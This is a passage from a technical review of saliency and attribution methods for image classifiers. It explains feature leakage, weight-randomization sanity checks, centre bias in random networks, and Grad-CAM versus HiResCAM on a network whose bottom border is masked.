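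The researchers trained a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, and both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting the whole null block to zero left the predicted class unchanged for almost every image. The gradient maps still highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, in which the gradient map of one image also highlights places where other images contain the decisive feature. They tested this explanation with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradient maps of networks trained on these images highlighted the digit but not the null block. The null pattern was still there, so its lines alone can't have caused the highlight in the first dataset. The difference was that the bottom block never contained a digit during training.

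Both kinds of network had learned where to expect the digit. Their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% when Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom. For the ResNet, they attribute this to the position cues that a convolutional network gets near the image border.

They got similar results when they repeated the experiments with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits. They also considered whether the highlights were left over from the random initial weights. On four ordinary image datasets, the gradients before and after training were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.002 and 0.009. Leftover weights are therefore unlikely to be a general explanation, but this result is weak evidence about pixels that never vary in training.

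Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block. The occlusion result is particularly informative because occlusion doesn't use gradients. It covers small patches of the image and measures how the output changes, so covering parts of the null block must have changed the output. This is compatible with the finding that zeroing the entire block almost never changed the predicted class, since a logit can fall without another class overtaking it.

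LRP behaved differently on the ResNet-18. In some images it highlighted only the null block. It also highlighted the null block on BlockMNIST-Top, where feature leakage can't be the reason, but it didn't do so for the fully connected network trained on the same dataset. The extra highlighting therefore probably comes from how LRP handles the ResNet's layers.

### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. Each image consists of d blocks, and its class y is +1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal y·u plus a little noise, where u is a fixed pattern. All the other blocks, including the entire second half, contain only noise.

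The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width that separates the two classes by the largest possible margin. If the noise is below 1/(10d), there is such a network whose gradient, for every image, has the same non-zero size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half.

The case of ten blocks with one number each and no noise shows why. A network can classify every image correctly by adding up the first five numbers:

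f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If the signal is in the first position, the first five numbers are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and f = 1. The gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so the map highlights four positions that are empty in this image. The network has to respond to these positions because the signal may be in any of them in another image. The gradient is also correct for the current image, since changing the second number to −1 would reduce the output to zero.

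But feature leakage doesn't explain the noisy corner in CIFAR-10. That corner never contained part of an object during training, so it corresponds to the second half of the blocks, where the theorem predicts a gradient of zero. The BlockMNIST-Top results fit this prediction, but those from Kim and colleagues' network don't. Kim and colleagues' task was harder, and their network made far more errors. Shah and colleagues' usual training settings also penalise large weights, which would shrink any weight that serves no purpose. Either difference might explain the discrepancy, but neither group's experiments isolate the cause.

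### Adversarially robust networks

When Shah and colleagues trained networks to be adversarially robust, the null block stayed dark in the networks' gradient maps. Adversarial training changes each training image, within a set limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. The robust networks were 99.99% accurate on BlockMNIST.

The five-number example suggests why this training helps. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.35 can lower all five, turning (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0.65, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35, −0.35). The sum falls from 1 to −0.75, mostly because of the four empty positions, and the network chooses the wrong class.

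A more robust network can ignore small values. Let each position contribute

ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(−3x − 1),

which is zero whenever x lies between −1/3 and 1/3. The original image then has an output of 2. After the attack, the first position contributes 0.95 and each of the others −0.05, so the output is 0.75 and the class is still correct. For the original image, the gradient is (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), which highlights only the position with the signal.

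This function has the form that Shah and colleagues propose for the robust network in their simplified dataset. They could not prove that adversarial training leads to it, so this part of the theory depends on a conjecture, which is supported by experiments on a very wide network.

As with the red beak, a zero gradient only means that small changes have no effect. If the second number becomes −1, the robust network's output falls from 2 to 0, just as the sum fell from 1 to 0. The robust network still needs to recognise a signal in the second position, but its gradient map for the original image doesn't show this.

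Robust networks also did better on ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. For a standard DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower with the top 20% of pixels than with the bottom 20%. With adversarial training, it was about 15 points higher with the top pixels. Like ROAR, this test assumes that retrained networks learn the same features as the original.

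### Sensitivity and class information

Changing a pixel can change the output even if the pixel carries no information about the class, and the reverse is also possible. For instance, a photographer's mark might appear in two corners of every picture of one class. If the network uses only the left mark, the right one carries class information but does not affect the output.

| Region | Does a small change affect the output? | Does the region carry class information? |
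|---|---|---|
| Digit in BlockMNIST | Yes | Yes |
| Null block, standard network | Yes | No |
| Null block, robust network | Hardly | No |
| Unused second mark | No | Yes |

A gradient map addresses the first question, but people often read it as an answer to the second. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients in the null block, which reflect "counterfactual changes" and seem natural in hindsight, could mislead a viewer into thinking that the null pattern was highly relevant to the prediction.

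Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, relate gradients to sensitivity mathematically. They divide an image into a signal, which depends on the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. For very small random noise, the distractor's share of the squared gradient equals the share of the output's variation caused by noise on the distractor. If a model has a gradient of 3 on a signal pixel and 1 on a distractor pixel, noise on the distractor alone produces 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, of the squared change that noise on both produces. A gradient on the distractor therefore measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes there.

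They also prove that an ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of each class for every image, has no gradient on the distractor. On this view, gradient on an uninformative region is a flaw in the network rather than in the map. The proof assumes that the distractor is independent of the class, and Srinivas and colleagues note that some datasets have no such region because even the background is related to the label.

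Suppressors, such as the lighting cues described in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), help a network even though they carry no class information. They are a poor explanation for Kim and colleagues' corner, because its random noise is unrelated to the rest of the photograph. The null block is less clear-cut, because it doesn't indicate which digit is present but does show that the digit is in the other block. *Feature salience* warns that attribution maps alone can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut.

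Other researchers have tried to change what the map measures. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) make a linear approximation of the model around one image and convert its weights into a pattern, much as PatternNet does. This reduced false highlights on a benchmark with known answers. Like PatternNet's maps, the resulting map may omit a suppressor that the model uses.

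*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) interprets the highlighted null block in BlockMNIST as a fault in the model. It defines feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artifacts, whereas Shah and colleagues used the term for what the gradient map highlights. Yang and colleagues started with a standard network that was 99.17% accurate and had a leakage score of 3.597. They edited its weights so that an image with the null block would produce the same internal activations as a cleaned version. Using a single cleaned image, this reduced the leakage score to 2.417 and the accuracy to 99.03%.

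The editing changed the network and not the attribution method, so the lower score suggests that at least part of the original highlight reflected how the network responded to the null block. The outputs of Shah and colleagues' networks were sensitive to the null pattern, but the networks gave almost the same predictions without it, so their decisions rarely depended on it. Whether this counts as "reliance" depends on whether the word refers to outputs or to decisions.

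## Untrained networks that produce object outlines and centred maps

The networks in the noisy-corner and BlockMNIST experiments had learned their tasks, so their highlights could reflect something training had put into the weights. If the weights are random, whatever the map highlights comes from the image, the architecture or the attribution rule.

### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For the weight test, they made maps with a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and mapped the same images again. In the main version, they replaced the weights in steps, from the layer nearest the output towards the input, so each step left fewer trained layers. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

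The label test uses a network trained on images with shuffled labels. A large network can memorise such labels, and this one matched them on more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. If a method's maps for this network look like its maps for a network trained on the correct labels, the method isn't sensitive to the relationship between images and labels.

They compared maps using several measures. One was the rank correlation of the pixel scores, calculated with and without their signs. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of scores patch by patch. Unrelated maps score about 0 and identical maps score 1.

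The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the weight test because they changed when the weights did. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights. Whether gradient × input and Integrated Gradients pass depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The researchers concluded that some methods are insensitive to both the weights and the labels.

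### How outlines survive random weights

Adebayo and colleagues show that convolution alone can produce outlines, using a network with one 3×3 kernel, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the kernel and on which nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state and every pixel gets the same gradient, but near an outline the states and gradients vary.

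Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the randomly drawn kernel is (1, −3, 1). The output is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 in the darker area and 3 − 9 + 3 = −3 in the brighter one, so the units there are off. Only the fourth unit, just before the step, is active, with an output of 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. The gradient is 0, 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, 0, which marks only the outline.

If the draw had produced (−1, 3, −1), every unit except the fourth would be active. With zero padding, the gradient would be 2, 1, 2, −2, 2, 1, 1, 2. The outline still stands out, even though neither kernel has been trained. Both borders also stand out, because a negative weight falls on the padding there.

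Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. If so, the effect was too weak to make the gradient map fail on Inception v3.

Multiplying the gradients by the input brings the image into the map more directly. For example, a small bright object on a black background, with the pixel values (0, 0, 0.9, 1, 0), can be multiplied by each of two sets of random gradients.

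| Random gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.7, 0.5, −0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.45, −0.6, 0) |
| (−0.3, 0.9, −0.8, 0.4, −0.5) | (0, 0, −0.72, 0.4, 0) |

Both maps highlight the object, although the gradients are unrelated to it. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.88 for absolute scores and −1 for signed scores. Over many random draws, the correlation for signed scores would average about zero, while the correlation for absolute scores would stay high.

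Integrated Gradients also multiplies by pixel values, so the signs of its scores matter a great deal. Sundararajan and Taly found that the method passes the weight test if the comparison uses signed scores. But a person looking at heat maps of absolute values would still see the object for both the trained and the randomised network.

Multiplying by the input copies values far from zero into the map, so the map of a photograph with black strips can show a bright frame even if the network is untrained.

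### How Guided Backprop recovers the image

Guided Backprop maps can resemble the input image even though the method doesn't multiply by the pixel values. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough kernels, the map is approximately the input image, whichever logit it is computed for.

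For example, a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, has the values (1, 0). Four kernels, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), respond to it with 1, 1, −1 and −1 respectively. Each kernel has two output weights, +1 and −1, which balance as random weights would on average.

- The gradient uses the two active kernels with both output weights, so everything cancels and the result is (0, 0).
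- Deconvnet drops the negative output weights but uses all four kernels, which also cancel to (0, 0).
- Guided Backprop drops both the negative output weights and the inactive kernels. It adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) and gets (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.

In a real random network the cancellation is imperfect, so the gradient and Deconvnet maps look like noise. Guided Backprop keeps only kernels that resemble the patch, so their average resembles it too. When the kernels are small, relatively few are needed. For 3×3 kernels on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

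Max-pooling makes Deconvnet behave much the same way, because it tends to select positions where a kernel responded positively. The match is imperfect, which Nie and colleagues think may explain the odd textures in Deconvnet maps.

Training changes the kernels, which no longer point evenly in all directions. Some patches then activate none of them and disappear from the map. A trained network's Guided Backprop map therefore recovers the image only partially and can leave out some of the background. The map still contains little information about the class. For a photograph of a tabby cat, switching from the highest logit to randomly chosen ones left VGG-16's Guided Backprop and Deconvnet maps almost the same but greatly changed the gradient map.

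Image recovery explains why a map shows twigs, feathers or a frame visible in the photograph, but not why it shows a bright border where the photograph has nothing. Nie and colleagues leave padding out of their proof and say this doesn't affect their analysis.

### Rules that lose the class on the way down

Some relevance rules start from the right class, but the relevance they assign depends less and less on that class in lower layers. Under LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in positive proportions. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class B starts with all of it on the second.

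| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each layer mixes the relevance a little more, and after four layers the two classes have nearly the same map. The weights of the later layers also no longer affect the map, since they only determine where the relevance starts. Mathematically, the product of the layers' matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, which can only produce multiples of a single map.

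Sixt and colleagues proved that this convergence happens for α = 1 and β = 0, and therefore for Deep Taylor in layers whose inputs cannot be negative. With α = 2 and β = −1 (written β = 1 in their paper, where the second term is subtracted), some proportions are negative and the proof no longer applies, but the maps still converged in their experiments. Even with α = 5, the maps converged considerably on ResNet-50. PatternNet is also prone to convergence, but they could not prove that PatternAttribution must converge. LRP-Z does not have this problem because it is equivalent to gradient × input, and DeepLIFT was the only modified backward pass they tested that did not converge.

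A bright corner in an α = 1, β = 0 map of a heron may therefore be equally bright in the map for "ostrich". Making the second map is a quick check that leaves the network intact. *CASE* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether a method's maps for competing classes agree too closely. It also proposes a version of Grad-CAM that compares the activations for the predicted class with those for a contrasting class, to reduce the overlap between the two maps.

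### Objections to the weight test

A random network and a trained one may produce similar maps because both maps are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so a random network can respond to nothing else, and a trained network should respond to the digit too. ImageNet photographs are less extreme, but many contain a single centred object. The dataset affects both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to test the maps, so a failed test may reflect the dataset more than the attribution method.

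They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random network would respond to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to decide whether an image was complete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. On all three tasks, Guided Backprop maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed. For the espresso and baboon, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso.

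These results show that Guided Backprop can reflect training, though Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps and don't measure how similar the maps are. The results don't refute Nie and colleagues, who kept the network fixed and changed the logit, because training a network to ignore baboons can alter its kernels so that baboon patches disappear from the map for every logit.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using similarity scores from the weight randomization test to rank methods. They also ran a version of pixel flipping on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with patches from a blurred copy. On pixel flipping, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP, which do badly in that test, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

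One reason for the mismatch is that noise does very well in the weight test. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the expected covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and C₂ = 0.0009, a customary value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the factor is about 0.009. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration points the same way: their gradient maps had an average SSIM of 0.00027 with random maps. The control in iNNvestigate that returns random noise would therefore pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, and some of their success may come from that.

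The other reason is that randomizing the later layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and made LRP maps before and after. The lake and grass stayed dark, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed bright.

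High activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. If the weights are random with mean zero and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most

1/2 − arctan(5)/π ≈ 0.06.

The same reasoning applies to borders. If padding has produced high activations along the border in a lower layer, those positions will probably still contribute strongly after the layers above are randomized. A bright border that appears both before and after this step could therefore be faithful to both the original and the partly randomized network. Disturbing the activations that cause it would require randomizing the lower layers as well.

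ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, so some information bypasses the layers in between. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. A very different map would have misrepresented this network.

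Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek are among the inventors of LRP. Their pixel-flipping result may depend on the blurred fill, as such rankings often do, and they acknowledge that the choice of fill affects the measurements. The argument about noise doesn't depend on that experiment. They accept that a map should change if the model's behaviour does, and recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization changes the map at all.

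Researchers still read too much into the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between its maps before and after the weights are randomized, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low correlations show that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they are faithful.

### Bright centres without training

Random networks can also produce maps that are bright in the middle. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports this centre bias in convolutional networks with random weights, even when the inputs are random too. The researchers changed parts of the architecture one at a time and traced the bias to zero padding, the growth of receptive fields and other design choices. Vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected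 layers) largely lacked it.

Random weights don't remove the bias, probably because a central pixel still has more paths to the output than a corner pixel (see the section on padding). In a single layer with a 3×3 kernel and a summed output, a corner pixel's gradient is the sum of four weights, while a central pixel's is the sum of nine. If the weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the sums typically have sizes of about √4 = 2 and √9 = 3. The corner is therefore dimmer on average, even though the weights partly cancel at both positions.

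For deeper random networks without ReLU units, the typical gradient is likewise proportional to the square root of the number of paths. After four layers, a corner has 19% as many paths as the centre, so its gradient is typically about 43% as large. As receptive fields approach the size of the image, the dim strip along the border spreads inwards until the whole map is dome-shaped. In a five-pixel row, for example, the path counts after four layers are 35, 60, 69, 60 and 35.

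The other architectures don't have this imbalance. Every pixel in a multilayer perceptron connects to every unit in the first layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others, so a corner patch has as many connections as a central one.

An earlier experiment showed that convolutional networks can also *learn* a central bias from padding. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) describes training convolutional networks to produce a square in the centre of their output, the point furthest from the padding. A network's ability to find the centre this way depends on its receptive field. Training on random crops disrupts the cue because the padding is no longer at a fixed distance from the target. That study concerned the networks' outputs, whereas the ICML paper finds the bias in attribution maps before any training.

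### Moving the object to a corner

When an object is in the centre of an image, we can't tell from a centred map whether the map follows the object. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* therefore introduces a corner-shift benchmark, which moves the object away from the centre, and a Center-Shift Index, which measures how the scores redistribute after the move. In trained networks, the scores shifted partly towards the object's new position, while in random networks the architecture still mostly determined the maps.

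A simple ratio, not the paper's own formula, illustrates the idea. It divides the distance that the average position of the map's scores moves by the distance that the object moves. If the object moves 84 pixels to the left and the average position does too, the ratio is 1. If the average position moves only 52 pixels to the left, the ratio is 0.62. A move of 4 pixels gives 0.05, which means that the map has barely moved with the object. Szabó and Horváth also moved objects, but they recorded the absolute difference between the two maps, which shows that the map changed but not whether the scores moved with the object.

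Centre bias can inflate the results of tests that reward a map for highlighting the object. For example, a map could be the same for every photograph, with brightness that falls linearly from the centre to zero at the borders, both horizontally and vertically. If the object's box takes up the middle half of the image's width and height, it covers 25% of the image but receives 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the map's total brightness, so on a dataset of centred objects the map would seem to locate them. If the same box were in a corner, its share would be only 25%.

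Centre bias can also make the maps of trained and random networks similar for reasons unrelated to the attribution rule, so a method can do badly in the weight test partly because of the network's architecture. Repeating the test with objects near the border would help to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the attribution rule. A dark border in a convolutional network's gradient map is weak evidence that the network ignored the border, since centre bias can darken it anyway. A bright corner is harder to dismiss because it appears despite that bias.

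### Models that neglect the periphery

Sometimes a map is bright only in the centre because the model neglects the rest of the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Each model chose between four descriptions for each of 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The correct description named both the object and the furniture. All 17 models did worse when the object was away from the centre. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 10.5%. The smallest drop, from 94.2% to 76.7%, was for OpenAI's larger CLIP model.

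Position may not explain the whole gap, since an object under a table can also be smaller or partly hidden. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures of equal size into the centre or the outer ring of a 7×7 grid. Across four models, accuracy on the smallest pictures averaged 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% in the outer ring. This gap is much smaller than the one measured without controlling for size, but the pictures were so tiny that the models often failed even in the centre.

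Many CLIP models are vision transformers, which showed little centre bias in the experiments with random weights, so their neglect of the periphery probably has another cause. In the models that Chew and colleagues examined most closely, a unit called the class token combines information from all the patches into one summary. In the last layer it drew mainly on the centre, although other patches still carried information about objects near the border. The summary of one photograph lost the concept "dog" when the dog was off-centre and regained it when the researchers drew a red circle around the dog.

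They also prevented the class token from drawing on itself in the last layer, which made it rely more on the patches. In four models, this raised accuracy on the off-centre photographs by an average of 8.9 percentage points. On the grids, it slightly improved accuracy in both positions, but the gap between the positions hardly changed (3.45 points before and 3.43 after). The change may therefore improve the summary in general more than it corrects the bias.

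If a model makes little use of the image periphery, its attribution map may correctly leave an object near the border dark. Moving an object to the border and recording the logit for its class helps to distinguish such a model from a biased map.

| Cause of the dark border | Logit after the move | Map after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Biased map | Stays high | Wrongly leaves the object dark |
| Model that neglects the periphery | Falls | Correctly leaves the object dark |

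The standard VGG-16 that Szabó and Horváth tested recognised few of the objects they moved to the image border, and its architecture would also tend to make its gradient maps fainter there.

Vision transformers also produce irrelevant bright patches in their attention maps, which show how much the model draws on each patch of the image. Darcet and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that large trained transformers store information about the whole image in a few patches with little content, often in plain background, and that these patches appear bright in the maps. The bright patches disappeared when the researchers gave the models extra tokens, called registers, to store this information.

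## Highlighted regions that cannot influence the output

Two research groups cut connections inside the network so that part of the image could no longer influence the output. This proves that the part has no effect, whereas moving an object to the border only shows how much the network responds to that area. A map that highlights the disconnected part is wrong, whatever the network has learned. Grad-CAM and related methods failed this test most clearly, and the formula shows why.

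### One weight for each feature map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a map that shows which part of a photograph supports one class rather than another. Their method starts from the feature maps A¹, A², … of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. For a class with the logit y, each feature map k gets the weight

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where Z is the number of positions in the feature map. The weight is therefore the gradient averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

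L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)

For VGG-16 this gives a 14×14 grid of scores, which the user enlarges to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because positions with negative scores probably belong to other classes.

The weight αₖ is the same at every position. If the classifier responds to a feature at the top of the image but not at the bottom, averaging the gradients removes the difference. Suppose a network has a single 2×2 feature map and its last layer computes the logit as twice the sum of the top row, with weights of zero for the bottom row. The average gradient is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.

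| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The logit is 2 + 4 = 6. The bottom row contributes nothing to it but gets 70% of the total Grad-CAM score, and the bottom-right corner is the brightest position. Raising the activation there from 4 to 400 would leave the logit at 6 and make the corner 100 times as bright.

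The last column is HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed as a replacement. It skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position:

L = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏ) ⊙ Aᵏ

HiResCAM is gradient × input with the feature maps in place of the pixels. If the network ends in a single fully connected layer, the scores are exactly the terms that the layer adds to its bias to get the logit. HiResCAM also keeps the sign of each gradient. If the gradients in the top row were 3 and −1, the average would be 0.5, and Grad-CAM would give the top-right position a positive score even though that position lowers the logit.

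### The less faithful map can look better

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer. For every class, the Grad-CAM maps differed from the terms of the logit, while the HiResCAM maps matched them perfectly. The algebra guarantees this match, because the researchers defined the correct answer by the formula that HiResCAM uses.

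Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, with five workers for each pair. For most classes, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true shapes, with a mean overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet variant. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging the gradients spreads the highlight beyond the places the model used, and that in these photographs the spread happens to cover more of the object. Someone choosing between the methods by eye would therefore tend to pick the less faithful one.

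Spreading can also make a sound model look bad. In two chest CT scans where the network had to detect lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart in one scan and the body wall in the other. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have suspected that the network relied on a shortcut. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

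Many networks don't have this problem. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets normally average each of the last feature maps over all positions before they compute the logits. Every position in a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at that layer. If Jia and colleagues kept their ResNet's average pooling and mapped the layer just before it, gradient averaging can't have caused the upper-left blob they found in Grad-CAM maps of semiconductor wafers.

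### A network cut off from the bottom border

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied this problem with a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, leaving 256 feature maps of size 14 × 14. In the first of the three fully connected layers that follow, they set all weights from the lowest 9 rows of these maps to zero and kept them at zero throughout training on ImageNet.

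Only the top 5 rows of the feature maps could then affect the logits. Positions deep in the network have wide receptive fields, so the fifth row still depends on pixels as far down as row 170 of 224. The 54 rows of pixels below that, which make up 24% of the image and include the whole bottom border and both lower corners, had no path to the output. The researchers call this strip the dead zone.

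The network still worked well. The correct class was among its five highest logits for 87.0% of the validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the mask. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. The researchers say the loss was small because objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

They then built two sets of 100 test images, one image for each of 100 animal classes. Each image has one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the dead zone.

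- For STACK-MIX, they took the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph and the bottom 54 rows of another. The images have a visible seam.
- For STACK-GEN, they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another and cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone. These look more natural.

The second animal makes the test harder to pass. Kernels that respond to the fox at the top of the image also respond to the fox at the bottom, so the feature maps are active in the region that the classifier cannot use. If that region had contained only empty lawn, it would probably have been highlighted less.

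The error is the norm of the map's scores in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by the norm of all the map's scores. This ratio is not the dead zone's share of the total brightness. A ratio of 22.7% means that about 5% of the map's squared scores are in the dead zone, and a completely uniform map would have a ratio of √0.24, or about 49%. The table gives the average ratio and its standard deviation.

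| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% ± 13.4 | 21.6% ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, rescaled using higher derivatives | 28.8% ± 8.1 | 28.5% ± 7.9 |
| XGradCAM | Gradient averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8% ± 9.0 | 22.8% ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | Class score after using the feature map to mask the image | 19.9% ± 10.3 | 18.5% ± 10.6 |
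| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the logit after setting the feature map to zero | 21.0% ± 9.9 | 20.8% ± 9.6 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised to keep the class score high | 32.7% ± 7.9 | 32.0% ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | Principal component of the feature maps | 51.7% ± 19.7 | 55.8% ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each position | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the dead zone to some extent, including Ablation-CAM, whose weights don't come from gradients. Ablation-CAM removes a whole feature map and measures the effect on the logit. This is a sensible way to measure how much the network depends on that feature, but the method then applies the same weight to every position in the map, including those with no effect. A better way of calculating the weight therefore doesn't help as long as there is only one weight per feature map.

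The differences between most of the methods are small compared with the variation between images, so the table is a poor guide to which is best. The test shows that these maps can highlight an active feature near a border even if that feature cannot affect the classifier's output. It doesn't show that the methods favour borders, since all of them except EigenCAM gave the bottom strip much less attribution than a uniform map would.

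### Dark where pixels do matter

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but it also leaves blank some regions that can affect the output. The gradient is zero in the lowest 9 rows of the feature maps, so for every photograph the enlarged HiResCAM map is blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Although the lowest 24% of the image has no effect on the logits, the 82 pixel rows above it can affect them through the wide receptive fields of higher rows in the feature maps.

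The guarantee from Draelos and Carin applies to positions in the last feature map, not to individual pixels. In this VGG network, each position depends on a square of up to 196×196 pixels. The enlarged map places the position's score over the centre of that square, which may be far larger than the bright spot. A bright lower-left corner in a HiResCAM map shows that the classifier used the activations there, but the leaves that caused them could be some distance away. Similarly, a dark border doesn't show that the border pixels had no effect.

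The guarantee also doesn't cover the masked network, which ends in three fully connected layers instead of one. HiResCAM still can't highlight the disconnected rows, because their activations don't affect the output and so have zero gradients. However, an activation with a gradient of zero can still affect the output, as in the red beak example.

### The same error before training

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can make this error in a network with random weights. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and a single linear layer. The linear layer has weights of zero for the lower half of the pooled feature maps, and all the other weights are random with a mean of zero. If there are more than 20 kernels, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position has a positive lower bound that increases with the brightness of the image patch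 there. This bound is the same for equally bright patches in the upper and lower halves.

This happens because each feature map's average gradient depends on the random weights for the upper half but multiplies activations in both halves. Before the final ReLU, each position's score is a sum of activations with random positive and negative weights, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which makes the average score positive.

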